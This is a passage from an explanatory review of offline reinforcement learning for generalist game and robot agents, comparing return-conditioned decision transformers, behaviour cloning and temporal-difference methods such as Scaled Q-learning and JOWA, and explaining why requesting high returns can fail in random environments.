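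Gallouédec and colleagues tested whether ambiguity matters on ten of the look-alike robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. A single network with no reward input still had an interquartile mean of 97.6% of the expert's score, so the starting position was usually enough to identify the task. Adding the reward made little difference. The network with rewards had a 51.8% chance of beating the one without, and the margin of error of 2.5 points includes 50%, which would mean no effect. They nevertheless call the improvement significant. The interquartile mean also excludes the tasks that ambiguity ruins. They found the largest gap from single-task networks in the plain average, which counts those failures.

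Ambiguity may have lowered scores more over the full set of 50 robot-arm tasks, where JAT averaged 62.8% and Gato 87.0%. In the basketball task, JAT scored 1.6, while the expert scored 628 and random play 2.8. Gallouédec and colleagues suspect that JAT couldn't tell which task it was facing in such cases. The gap between JAT and Gato could also have other causes, since JAT is a sixth of Gato's size and the two teams measured scores against different experts.

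Across all its control tasks, JAT had an interquartile mean of 65.8% of the expert score, and it exceeded the human level in 21 of 57 Atari games. Some of its skill may come from learning to predict the next observation, which Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer don't do. In a trial on six tasks, giving this prediction a very small weight in the loss raised the score from 94.5% to 99.1%. Giving it as much weight as action prediction seemed to hinder learning.

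### Naming a task and teaching one

Language models can learn some unfamiliar tasks from a demonstration in the prompt, but Gato showed no sign of this ability. In early tests on new environments, it did not do significantly better with a demonstration than without one. Changing the structure of the prompts also made very little difference.

Reed and colleagues blame the short context. An image can take up more than a hundred tokens, so a 1,024-token context may cover only a few moments of play. Thirteen steps of *Tennis* show a court and two players, which is enough for Gato to use tennis skills already in its weights, but they don't show how to win a point. *Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization* (2022) deliberately uses prompts that are long enough to identify a task but too short to imitate.

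In *REGENT*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024) got around the limit by choosing more carefully what goes into the context. Before each action, their program searches a few demonstrations of the new task for the 19 moments most like the present one, then gives the network those moments and the actions that followed. Their agent, with 139 million parameters, handled unseen games and robot tasks without further training. It outperformed JAT even after they had fine-tuned JAT on demonstrations of the new tasks. Copying the action from the single closest moment, without a neural network policy, also performed competitively.

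These results suggest that an agent can learn a good deal from a few well-chosen examples. But the REGENT network was trained with retrieved examples at every step, and its design favors the retrieved action when the match is close. Only a quarter of Gato's training sequences included prompts, always for tasks that it was also learning through ordinary training. This did little to encourage learning skills from a prompt, so a longer context might not have been enough.

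### What a recording and a number leave open

Zhu describes a generalist policy as one that takes two inputs, the information available to the agent and the objective of the task. The second input lets one policy perform many tasks. It can be a target return or a demonstration, but these specify different things.

Suppose a second game used the same cave but gave nine points for lighting a lamp instead of opening the chest. A request for ten points would fit either game, and a network that couldn't tell them apart might head for the wrong object. A recording that ends with an open chest shows which game is being played. It gives less information about how well to play. Showing Gato a clumsy demonstration might not produce clumsy play, because the network learned few clumsy moves. Reed and colleagues list prompt quality among the factors that may affect performance, but they don't measure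 its effect.

| | Target return | Demonstration prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Which task | Left to the observation | Shown by the recording |
| How well | Set by the number, in principle at any level | Set mainly by the filter on the training data |
| Training data | Scored episodes of mixed quality | Enough episodes close to expert level |
| At playing time | A sensible number, or a program that forecasts one | A successful recording of the task |

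Recorded demonstrations were easy to get in Gato's own tests because expert agents had already performed every task. For a new robot, however, someone has to guide the arm through the job at least once, with the same kinds of sensors and controls. Specifying a target return avoids that work but requires a score that measures success at the task. Atari games provide one, but for a task like washing dishes, an engineer would have to define a score before requesting a particular return.

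An agent can also use both kinds of request. *Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization* prompts the network with short pieces of recorded play in which each step is labeled with its return. The recording can therefore identify the task, and the network can still learn how behavior varies with the return.

### Instructions in words

An agent that follows written instructions needs neither a recording nor a score when it plays. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a shift from Gato, which needed separate action codes for different domains, toward agents such as SIMA. SIMA follows written instructions in 3D games and acts through a keyboard and mouse.

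*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) uses written instructions to specify tasks for robots, video games and phone apps. Its agent, GEA, starts from a seven-billion-parameter language model that can read text and images. GEA receives a short description of the body and its controls, an instruction and a few recent observations. For an Atari game, the instruction gives the game's name, aim and rules. GEA writes simple actions as words, such as "pick apple", and robot movements in a learned code whose symbols replace rarely used tokens in the language model's vocabulary.

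GEA first learns much as Gato did, by copying 2.2 million successful episodes. The instruction specifies the task, and the selection of episodes again determines how well it learns to perform. But experts rarely make mistakes, so their episodes contain few examples of how to recover from one. Szot and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which GEA practices in three simulated domains and learns to increase its reward through ordinary reinforcement learning. They continued the copying at a low weight to preserve its other skills.

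| Domain | After copying | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a named object in an unfamiliar house | 60.5 | 82.5 |
| Procgen video games | 36.1 | 44.0 |
| Planning household tasks | 15.5 | 50.0 |
| Average of all other domains | 69.5 | 70.5 |

The video game scores are percentages of expert performance, and the other two named domains use success rates. Practice seems to matter more than extra recordings. In a smaller version of GEA, reinforcement learning through live practice raised success at picking up objects from 57% to 83%. Copying 10,000 of the agent's own successes lowered the success rate, and so did offline reinforcement learning on a similar number of its successes and failures. The second stage also restores a training process that directly favors high reward, which return conditioning had removed. A user can still change GEA's task by changing the instruction,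 but the push toward success comes from training that changes the weights.

GEA succeeded every time in the basketball task, which JAT never learned, and in two others where JAT had scored about 1% of the expert level. GEA is told its task in words, which would explain the difference if JAT failed because it couldn't tell which task it was doing. But GEA is also about 36 times as large and started with extensive knowledge of images and language.

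GEA's Atari results are weaker. Szot and colleagues say that GEA outperforms Gato, by 32.7% to 30.9%, but GEA's figure is a percentage of the human score and Gato's is a percentage of the expert's, so the comparison means little. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer is a better comparison because it learned from the same collection of DQN recordings. GEA copied the best tenth of the episodes, while Lee and colleagues used whole training runs and labeled the returns. Szot and colleagues give the older system's score as 85%, without explaining why this is lower than the interquartile mean of 126% that Lee and colleagues reported. Either figure is more than twice GEA's. The return labels may explain part of the gap, though GEA also had to learn many other kinds of task. GEA had scored 40.3% on Atari before its practice in the other domains, so the second stage lowered its score by nearly a fifth.

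## When does asking for a high return fail to produce one?

In the cave game, nothing is random, so a well-trained policy can always earn the ten points a user requests. Many other tasks, such as card games or driving in traffic, involve chance, and requesting a higher return in them can lower an agent's score.

### Lucky gamblers

Suppose a game consists of one choice. The safe option always gives 5 points. The gamble gives 10 points one time in five and otherwise nothing, so it averages 2. A hundred recorded players split evenly between the two.

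| Choice | Ended with 0 | Ended with 5 | Ended with 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Gamble | 40 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

Everyone who scored 10 had gambled, and Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(gamble | 10) = P(10 | gamble) × P(gamble) / P(10) = 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1

A policy asked for 10 points therefore always gambles and averages 2, while the same policy asked for 5 always plays safe and gets 5. Asking for 10 fails because conditioning on that return excludes the forty gambles that lost. More recordings wouldn't help, because the policy has already learned the frequencies correctly. Cloning only the best tenth of the episodes fails the same way, since all ten are winning gambles. Temporal-difference learning averages over wins and losses, so it chooses the safe option.

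Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that a modest target doesn't always solve the problem. In their example, one action always pays 1 point, while another pays 1 point half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Players try both equally often. One third of the episodes that end with 1 point are then lucky gambles, so a policy asked for 1 point averages

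2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

The user has asked for a return that the safe action guarantees, and still loses points on average.

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy can reliably deliver an outcome only if

P(next state | history, actions) = P(next state | history, actions, outcome).

Knowing how the episode ended must not change the odds of anything the environment does along the way. A return of 10 fails this test in the first game because the gamble pays off 20% of the time overall, but 100% of the time in episodes that ended with 10 points. A return of 5 passes because the safe option involves no luck.

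Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with an average that evens out the luck:

1. One network sorts the episodes into groups. A second network tries to use the group labels to predict what the environment will do next, and the training procedure adjusts the groups until the labels no longer help it. The labels must still help to predict the player's actions, which prevents the first network from putting every episode in one group.
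2. The program works out the average return of each group.
3. A return-conditioned policy learns from the same episodes, with these averages as labels.

In the first game, the gambles would form one group, labeled 2, and the safe choices another, labeled 5, so the better choice would now have the higher label.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning, a temporal-difference method for offline data. In the table, 1.0 is the best possible average:

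| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *Connect Four*, against an erratic opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Simplified *2048*, a sliding-tile puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper is inconsistent about the Decision Transformer's score in *Connect Four*, which is no more than 0.2 according to the text. In *2048*, the Decision Transformer did no better when trained on all five million frames than on 5% of them. ESPER did improve with more data, but it lacks some of the simplicity that made return conditioning attractive, because it needs a reasonably good model of the environment and its two competing networks can be sensitive to training settings.

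### Conditions for success

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when a request for a return will produce it. They first assume unlimited data and a network that learns the recorded frequencies perfectly. Their guarantee has three conditions:

- **Coverage.** From every starting point, at least a share α of the recorded episodes earned the target return.
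- **Near-determinism.** At each step, the environment departs from its usual response with a probability of at most ε.
- **Consistency.** The program subtracts each reward from the target as the agent collects it.

If a game lasts H steps and each step pays between 0 and 1 point, then

target return − average return obtained ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H².

With no randomness, ε is zero and the policy earns at least the target return on average. Asking for the best possible return then produces the best possible play, if the recordings include that return.

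A little randomness can matter a lot when the target return is rare in the data. Suppose a game lasts ten steps and an action has an unexpected result once in a thousand steps. If a tenth of the recorded episodes reached the target, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 points. If only one episode in a hundred did, the bound rises to 10.2 points, which is more than the game's maximum score and so guarantees nothing.

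Sometimes no target return will make the policy reliably choose the better action. Suppose a good action scores 1 point 95% of the time and a bad one scores 1 point 5% of the time, but the recorded players chose the bad action 95% of the time. The episodes that scored 1 point then split evenly between the two actions, since 0.05 × 0.95 equals 0.95 × 0.05. A policy asked for 1 point therefore chooses the good action only half the time and averages 0.5 points, when always choosing it would average 0.95. The only other return on record is 0, and asking for that makes the policy choose the bad action almost every time.

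### When the best episodes are too rare

Even without randomness, the coverage condition can require an enormous amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example that amounts to a choice between two rooms. In the first room, each press of a button earns 1 point, but recorded players press it only 10% of the time. In the second, each press earns half a point, and recorded players press it half the time. Any other action earns nothing.

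Earning five points takes five presses in the first room, which happens in about one in 100,000 visits, and ten presses in the second, which happens in about one in 1,000. A request for 5 points therefore sends the agent to the worse room about 99% of the time. To direct the agent to the first room, the request would have to exceed what the second room can give. With 20 chances to press, the second room gives at most 10 points, and fewer than one recorded episode in ten billion would exceed that. A temporal-difference method needs only a few recorded presses of each button, because it can calculate the value of many presses from the value of one.

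A neural network might fill such gaps by generalizing, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point moving around a plane. The recordings came from a random walk that drifted toward one corner. The point earned 1 for each step in a central goal and lost 1 for each step in a ring around it. Almost any walk that reached the goal spent longer in the ring, so few episodes, if any, had a positive return. The return-conditioned policies never learned to achieve one. When the reward instead rose gradually toward the goal, they performed well, though not as well as the best temporal-difference method.

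### Joining two halves

Recordings sometimes contain every step of a good route but no episode that follows it all the way. Suppose some players enter the cave by the main entrance, reach a crossroads, turn into a dead end and score nothing. Others enter by a side door, reach the same crossroads and continue to the chest for 9 points. An agent that starts at the main entrance should follow the first group to the crossroads and the second group from there, which researchers call stitching.

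Temporal-difference learning can combine the two kinds of episode. It learns from the side-door episodes that the crossroads is worth 9 points and from the main-entrance episodes how to get there, so it passes the value of 9 back to the main entrance. Return conditioning instead labels each whole episode with the return that episode earned. Every episode that began at the main entrance earned zero, so the network has no example of what to do there when the requested return is 9.

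The agent may still reach the crossroads by copying the usual first moves. A network given only the agent's current position could then reach the chest by copying the players who came in by the side door. A decision transformer is also given the path the agent has taken, and in the recordings everyone who took that path turned into the dead end.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found this pattern in a test with the moving point. A small network without memory, like the one Emmons and colleagues had used, did almost as well as the temporal-difference methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When the researchers added recordings in which the point headed in a third direction from the start, the small network failed too. It had succeeded earlier by copying the most common first move, not by responding to the request for a high return.

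The Multi-Game Decision Transformer may be somewhat less prone to this problem. Its input covers only the last quarter of a second, and its expert action inference draws a new target at every step, so it could switch to a high target once it reached the crossroads, though its usual behavior would still have to take it there.

### Repeating the training

The 2019 algorithms kept retraining on the agent's own new episodes. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) proved that this retraining need not correct the errors caused by luck, no matter how many rounds it runs.

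In one example, users ask the agent to reach a place instead of a score. The agent tries to go left or right and ends up on the side it chose 60% of the time. Users request each side equally often. The best policy is to try to go where the user asks, which succeeds 60% of the time.

Suppose training starts from random play. Of the episodes that end on the left, 60% began with an attempt to go left, and the rest began with an attempt to go right that went wrong. The trained policy copies both groups. Asked for the left side, it tries to go left 60% of the time and succeeds with probability

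0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

A second round of training changes nothing because the requests are evenly divided, so the agent still tries each side half the time and the new episodes have the same proportions as the old ones. Starting from the best policy doesn't help either, since one round of training cuts its success rate from 60% to 52%. The method relabels every failed attempt to go right as a good example of how to go left.

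Schmidhuber proposed this kind of repetition only for deterministic environments, but later practical versions were also tested in random ones. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers some reassurance for almost deterministic environments by proving that the learned policies and their success rates change continuously as randomness approaches zero, both after a finite number of rounds and in the long run. It also gives explicit estimates of how much they can change. This fits the guarantee from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, in which the possible shortfall shrinks to zero with ε if α stays fixed.

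### Mistaking one's own moves for evidence

An agent that handles several tasks can also fail by misidentifying the task. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe one cause, which they call "self-delusion". It affects models that learn from experts who knew something the models can't see.

Suppose half the recorded players were told to open a chest on the left side of a cave, and half were told to light a lamp on the right. Nothing on the screen shows which task it is. The players are skilled and step toward their goal nine times in ten. A network trained on these recordings now has to open the chest, but it has no information about the task, so its first step is equally likely to go either way. Suppose it goes right. The network then treats this step as if an expert had taken it:

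P(lamp | one step right) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The figure steps right next with a probability of 0.82. If it does, the probability of the lamp task rises to almost 99% and the figure keeps walking the wrong way, even though nothing in the cave is evidence for the lamp. Inferring the task from the moves was sound in the recordings, where the players' moves revealed what they had been told, but the network chose its own first move effectively at random.

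Written out, the mistaken calculation is

P(task | actions, results) ∝ P(task) × P(actions | task) × P(results | task, actions).

Ortega and colleagues show that an agent should leave out the middle factor for actions it chose itself. In causal inference, these actions are interventions, so the agent can learn from their results but not from the fact that it chose them.

The error can persist despite contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert knew which machine was best and chose it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the agent tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third. But the mistaken calculation also multiplies the odds by six, because an expert would be six times as likely to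 choose machine 3 if it were the best, so the odds double. In one run, the agent chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it paid out only five times. The agent settled on the wrong machine in two of the three published runs. In three runs with the corrected calculation, it found the best machine each time.

A demonstration helps because it comes from someone who knows the task. Two recorded steps to the left would raise the probability of the chest task to almost 99% before the agent moves. If the agent then stepped right by mistake, the probability would fall only to 90%, so the agent would probably turn back. A recording that ends with the open chest would leave no doubt about which task it is.

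An expert can also give feedback during training, which Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching. The agent chooses a step, and the expert then reveals what they would have done. The network is trained to predict the expert's choice, but the episode continues from the step the agent took. After a random step to the right, the expert still points left in every chest episode, which is half of all episodes. The network therefore learns that its own step is not evidence about the task.

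This correction requires an expert who is present and knows the task. Recordings can't replace the expert, because they don't show what would happen after the agent departs from the recorded moves. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning to correct the error from recordings alone an open problem.

They add that choosing a target return can cause the same kind of mistake. In the gambling game, asking for 10 points is in effect falsely telling the agent that the gamble will pay off.

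### How closely scores follow requests

Chen and colleagues reported that requested and obtained returns rose together. The two can still be far apart, as Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) found in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*. For each task, they chose seven evenly spaced targets between roughly the worst and best returns in the recordings. They rescaled returns so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest was 100, then averaged the distance between the target and the return obtained. On this scale, an agent that always scored 50 would have an average error of 28.6.

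| Test | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated locomotion, average of 12 datasets | 19.5 | 10.8 |
| *Breakout* | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| *Pong* | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| *Qbert* | 184.1 | 40.7 |
| *Seaquest* | 42.5 | 21.0 |

In *Qbert* and *Seaquest*, the original Decision Transformer does worse than the agent that always scores 50, and in the other two games it does only moderately better. The *Qbert* figure varied widely among the three trained copies. How closely a model matches the requested return also depends on the recordings used to train it. On one locomotion dataset, the improved model still had an error of 36.3.

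An agent can miss its target return and still perform well. When controlling a simulated four-legged walker, the Decision Transformer scored far above every target, including the low ones. It didn't slow down as its score approached the requested total.

Tanaka and colleagues think the network gives too little attention to the return. A transformer divides a fixed amount of attention among its inputs, and in the walker test the first layer gave most of it to the observations and very little to the target. Their version processes the returns separately to ensure that the network uses them. One new component processes only recent target returns. Another uses the current target to rescale the features of the observation and action, much as the 2019 networks multiplied other signals by the command. In tests on four locomotion datasets, the rescaling reduced the error more than the other component.

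The paper gives conflicting figures for the overall improvement. According to the introduction, errors fell by 54.9% in locomotion and 34.4% in Atari, but the detailed results imply reductions of about 45% in locomotion and 69% in Atari.

In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested several newer variants, including the one from Tanaka and colleagues, and again found large gaps between target and score. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing the target had almost no effect on the score.

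Their remedy adds a learned estimate of each action's expected return. During training, the program moves the target slightly up or down and compares the actions the network chooses for the two targets. It penalizes the network if the higher target leads to an action with a lower expected return. This rule should also discourage the bad gamble, since it penalizes the network when asking for 10 yields an average of 2 but asking for 5 yields 5. But the estimate comes from temporal-difference learning, as it did when Kumar and colleagues conditioned on advantage.

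### Better targets for the same network

A poor choice of target can lower the best score, which matters even to a user who only wants the best possible play and may not care whether a request for 40 produces 40. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer sometimes draws unattainable targets, for which α is zero and the guarantee from Brandfonbrener and colleagues doesn't apply.

Tatematsu and Wachi's game-specific targets raised the interquartile mean by 28%, but they helped for different reasons in different games. In *Krull*, correcting the network's forecast of returns was enough to produce the sixfold increase. In *Atlantis*, the same correction alone reduced the score from 394% to −27%, while replacing the assumed preference for high returns with counts from the recordings raised it to 1,555%.

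Tatematsu and Wachi ran one trained model 50 times per game, and scores in some games varied greatly between runs. The original *Atlantis* average of 394% had a standard deviation of 993 percentage points, so small changes in individual games may be noise. They measured only how high the agent scored, not how closely it matched its targets. They suggest a modified version could produce intermediate play but leave this to future work.

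### What Atari can hide

Paster and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks hide the problem of luck because Atari games and simulated locomotion are nearly deterministic. Sticky actions add some randomness to the recordings, but Lee and colleagues tested their agent without sticky actions.

That mismatch could make risky play look like skill. Suppose a player can squeeze past a fast car only if the joystick responds at once. With sticky actions, the move can fail up to a quarter of the time, and the players with the highest returns tend to be the ones who got lucky. The agent therefore learns to take the risk when asked for a high return. If the joystick always responds during testing, the move succeeds every time and the test doesn't reveal the risk. Testing the same agent with sticky actions at several target returns would show how much this matters. If luck were a serious problem, scores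 would fall most at the highest targets.

Some kinds of chance remain even with sticky actions switched off. The network's input covers only a quarter of a second of play, so it leaves out some of what will affect the game, and this hidden information has the same effect on the network as luck.

Other features of the Atari tests can conceal the remaining failures. The screen usually identifies the game, so self-delusion about the task is unlikely. Lee and colleagues excluded games in which the recorded player had learned too little, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when good episodes are extremely rare. They also asked only for expert play, so they did not test whether the agent would miss a modest target. Restoring sticky actions would not expose any of these problems.

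## Do these agents improve with size, and is conditioning the reason?

In 2022, the best argument for return conditioning was that it improved as the network grew, while temporal-difference learning did not. Lee and colleagues trained the Multi-Game Decision Transformer with 10, 40 and 200 million parameters. Its average score on the 41 training games rose with each increase in size, reaching 95% of the human level at 40 million parameters and 126% at 200 million. They also trained conservative Q-learning (CQL), a temporal-difference method for offline data, at four sizes from about 5 to 120 million parameters, and its score stayed flat.

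Later work confirmed that return-conditioned agents improve with size, but conditioning is not the reason. Agents trained with temporal-difference learning also improve with size, given a suitable network, and they learn much better from poor recordings than return-conditioned agents do.

### The first comparisons

Lee and colleagues blamed temporal-difference learning for CQL's flat results, arguing that it becomes less stable when a large network learns many games at once. They also tried purer forms of temporal-difference learning, which did worse than CQL.

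But the two agents also differed in architecture and training, not just in objective. Instead of a transformer, CQL used Impala, a convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters. The decision transformer trained for 10 million steps on batches of 2,048 sequences, while CQL trained for 1 million steps on batches of 256, or about one-eightieth as many examples. Larger batches made little difference to CQL, but Lee and colleagues don't mention trying a longer run.

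Gato's results are another reason to doubt that conditioning explains the improvement. Reed and colleagues trained versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After the same number of training tokens, the larger versions had higher average scores across the control domains. Gato's main model has no target return, so a transformer can improve with size through behavior cloning alone, at least when engineers have removed the poor episodes. But on Lee and colleagues' unfiltered recordings, methods other than the decision transformer leveled off or improved much more slowly.

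### Return conditioning without the transformer

Lee and colleagues also built a return-conditioned agent on the Impala network, at about 5, 30 and 60 million parameters. It saw the same four screens as the decision transformer, but only the latest return, action and reward. This helps to separate the effect of the objective from that of the network:

| | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
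| Return conditioning | Beats CQL at every size, but doesn't improve with size | Scores highest and improves with size |
| CQL | Scores lowest and doesn't improve with size | No result |

Return conditioning beat CQL on the same convolutional network, Impala, so the objective did help. But return conditioning improved with size only in the transformer. In *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) point out that the convolutional version got worse as it grew, and they conclude that the Impala network largely caused CQL's poor results at larger sizes.

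### Making temporal-difference learning scale

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues kept CQL's basic objective. It adds a penalty to the usual temporal-difference error:

loss = α [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + temporal-difference error

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of the recorded move, and the sum covers every possible move. The penalty grows when the network's estimates for other moves exceed its estimate for the recorded one. If the recorded move in the cave is worth 9 points and the network wrongly estimates digging at the wall at 50, the part in brackets is about 41, and training lowers the estimate for digging. If the estimate for digging is 0, the penalty almost disappears.

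Their agent, Scaled Q-learning, combines this objective with three design changes:

- It uses a ResNet, a type of convolutional network popular in image recognition. Learned weights for each region of the screen preserve information about where things are, which the usual averaging would discard.
- It predicts probabilities for 51 possible values between −20 and 20, instead of a single value.
- It rescales the network's internal description of each screen to a fixed length before estimating values.

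Predicting probabilities may help because values differ so much between games. Suppose a typical value is 2 in one game and 20 in another, and the network is wrong by 10% in both. The squared errors are 0.04 and 4, so the second game contributes a hundred times as much to the loss. Predicting probabilities turns the problem into classification, where the error depends much less on the scale of the values. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, since their squared-error version already included a correction for differences in reward scale.

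They tested the changes by removing them one at a time from the largest network in their main experiments, which has about 80 million parameters. The scores are medians, as percentages of the human level:

| Feature | Games | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights for screen regions | 40 | 54.9 | 98.9 |
| Probabilities instead of single values | 40 | 59.5 | 98.9 |
| Rescaled description of the screen | 6 | 80.4 | 98.0 |
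| CQL's penalty on other moves | 40 | 11.1 | 98.9 |

The penalty isn't new, but it matters more as the number of games grows. Removing it cut the interquartile mean from 223% to 188% in a six-game test and from 114% to 13.5% across 40 games.

Larger ResNets scored higher whether they predicted probabilities or single values. Temporal-difference learning can therefore improve with size even without a target return or a transformer. Unlike the decision transformer, though, Scaled Q-learning has a separate output layer for each game, so it requires the game to be identified.

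### A near tie on good recordings

When both agents learned from complete DQN training runs, Scaled Q-learning had an interquartile mean of 114.1% on 40 games, against 111.8% for the 200-million-parameter decision transformer. Its median was also higher, at 98.9% against 78.2%, and it scored higher in 24 of the games. It used less than half as many parameters and about half as many recorded steps.

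The decision transformer's 111.8% and the 126% that Lee and colleagues reported come from the same game scores. They differ only because Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues left out one of the 41 games, *Road Runner*. With 41 games, the interquartile mean excludes the ten highest and ten lowest scores and averages the middle 21. The decision transformer scored about seven times the human level in *Road Runner*, so that game was already excluded as one of the ten highest. Without it, *Assault*, at about 416%, becomes one of the ten highest and is excluded instead. The remaining 20 games average about 112%.

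The absence of one game thus lowered the decision transformer's average by 14 points, about six times the 2.3-point gap between the two agents. Each result also comes from a single training run, and both teams tested without sticky actions, so a lead this small is close to a tie.

### A large gap on beginners' recordings

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues also trained both agents on only the first fifth of each DQN run, when DQN was still learning. The play in these recordings had an interquartile mean score of 51%. Scaled Q-learning scored 77.8%, while the decision transformer scored 30.6%, well below the play it had learned from. A likely reason is that expert action inference conditions on returns that DQN rarely, if ever, earned so early in training.

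Scaled Q-learning beat the decision transformer in 28 of the 40 games, sometimes by a wide margin, as in *Breakout*, where it scored 351 to 39. But the two agents also had different networks, so a better test of the objective is to compare Scaled Q-learning with a behavior-cloning agent that Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues trained with the same network on the same recordings. Scaled Q-learning beat that agent in 31 of the 40 games, so learning values helps when the recordings are poor.

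The network may still explain part of the decision transformer's lower scores. The cloned ResNet scored 275 in *Breakout*, seven times the decision transformer's score, without learning any values. The comparison doesn't include a return-conditioned ResNet, which would have shown how much of the gap came from conditioning.

Extra size also helped the decision transformer less consistently with the beginners' data. The 200-million-parameter version beat the 40-million version in 26 of the 40 games with the full data, but each version won 20 with the beginners' data. The larger version still had the higher interquartile mean there, about 31% against 24%, but neither came close to the average of the recordings.

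### Planning with a learned simulator

*Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) combined temporal-difference learning with a transformer. Its agent, JOWA, also learns a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action and can serve as a simulator.

One network compresses each screen into 36 tokens. A transformer then reads up to eight moments of play and learns two things at once. Some of its outputs predict the next screen, the reward and whether the game will end. Another estimates the value of each move, using CQL's penalty and probabilities over possible values. Both kinds of error train the same transformer:

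loss = 0.1 × prediction loss + value loss

During play, the program uses the simulator to look two moves ahead. It tries the moves with the highest estimated values, keeps the most promising sequences and scores each one by

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² max Q(s₂, a),

which adds the two predicted rewards to the estimated value of the best next move. The discount γ (gamma) gives later rewards slightly less weight. The program then plays the first move of the best sequence.

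Looking ahead can correct a bad estimate. Suppose the figure in the cave stands between two passages, and the network rates the left one at 8 points and the right one at 7. If the chest is two moves to the right, simulating those moves accurately will show that the right passage is worth 9 points, and the figure will go right.

Cheng and colleagues trained JOWA on 15 Atari games, using a random tenth of the data from two complete DQN runs. They retrained the earlier agents on the same data, with the same number of training steps and the same batch size:

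| Agent | Parameters (millions) | Interquartile mean (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JOWA | 150 | 78.9 | 45.6 |
| JOWA without planning | 150 | 50.8 | — |
| Elastic Decision Transformer | 200 | 50.2 | 40.0 |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | 200 | 49.8 | 39.1 |
| FICC, which also learns a world model | 85 | 43.3 | 39.0 |
| Scaled Q-learning | 80 | 42.0 | 38.7 |
| Behavior cloning | 120 | 32.9 | 19.7 |

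Nearly all of JOWA's lead over the decision transformer comes from planning. Without it, JOWA is only one point ahead. Planning also slowed JOWA from 10.8 frames a second to 1.3 in a test on seven games.

The interquartile mean makes JOWA's lead look larger than it is in a typical game. JOWA's 78.9% is the mean of its middle nine scores, and three games, *Carnival*, *Name This Game* and *Star Gunner*, contribute about two-thirds of the total. By the median, JOWA leads the original decision transformer by only 6.5 points. But it exceeds the human level in six of the 15 games, compared with three for the decision transformer.

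JOWA improves with size whether or not it plans, but the benefit of planning varies oddly:

| Parameters (millions) | Without planning (%) | With planning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27.1 | 37.1 |
| 70 | 45.1 | 47.6 |
| 150 | 50.8 | 78.9 |

As the network grows, the benefit falls from 10 points to 2.5 and then jumps to 28. It should have risen steadily if a larger network simply made a better simulator. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that larger versions do worse in some games. In *Star Gunner*, for example, the 70-million-parameter version scored 21,700 and the largest scored 18,150.

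Learning to predict the game also helps JOWA choose better moves. In a six-game test of the 40-million-parameter version, removing the prediction loss cut the interquartile mean from 112% to 66%. Training on simulated play, however, lowered the score to 46%, possibly because the simulator's errors built up over successive steps.

### Why the ranking reversed

Scaled Q-learning easily beat the decision transformer on data from only the start of DQN's training. It lost, by 42.0% to 49.8%, in Cheng and colleagues' comparison, which sampled randomly from all of DQN's training and so included skilled play. Both tests used 10 million steps per game, so the amount of data can't explain the different results. Return conditioning can work well with a small amount of data if that data includes enough good episodes, and learning values helps more when good episodes are scarce.

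Differences in training may also have contributed. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues trained Scaled Q-learning for 10 million steps and said its scores were still rising, whereas Cheng and colleagues trained every agent for 1.75 million steps. They also had to reproduce Scaled Q-learning because the released code didn't run as supplied. Their decision transformer saw less than a twentieth as many training sequences as in Lee and colleagues' original run. Shorter training would give an advantage to a method that learns quickly, even if another method would eventually score higher.

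JOWA's win doesn't show that learning values is better than return conditioning either, because Cheng and colleagues gave the decision transformer neither a simulator for planning nor the task of predicting the next screen. It could probably have used both, since predicting screens doesn't require value estimates, and a program could request a high return, simulate several of the policy's suggested moves and compare the results.

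### The price of generality

A generalist agent shares its parameters among all its tasks, which can lower its score on each one. Reed and colleagues measured this effect by training a network of Gato's size only on Atari. It exceeded the average human in 44 of 51 games, while Gato did so in 23. In the other seven games, the expert agents whose recorded play it learned from were also below the human level.

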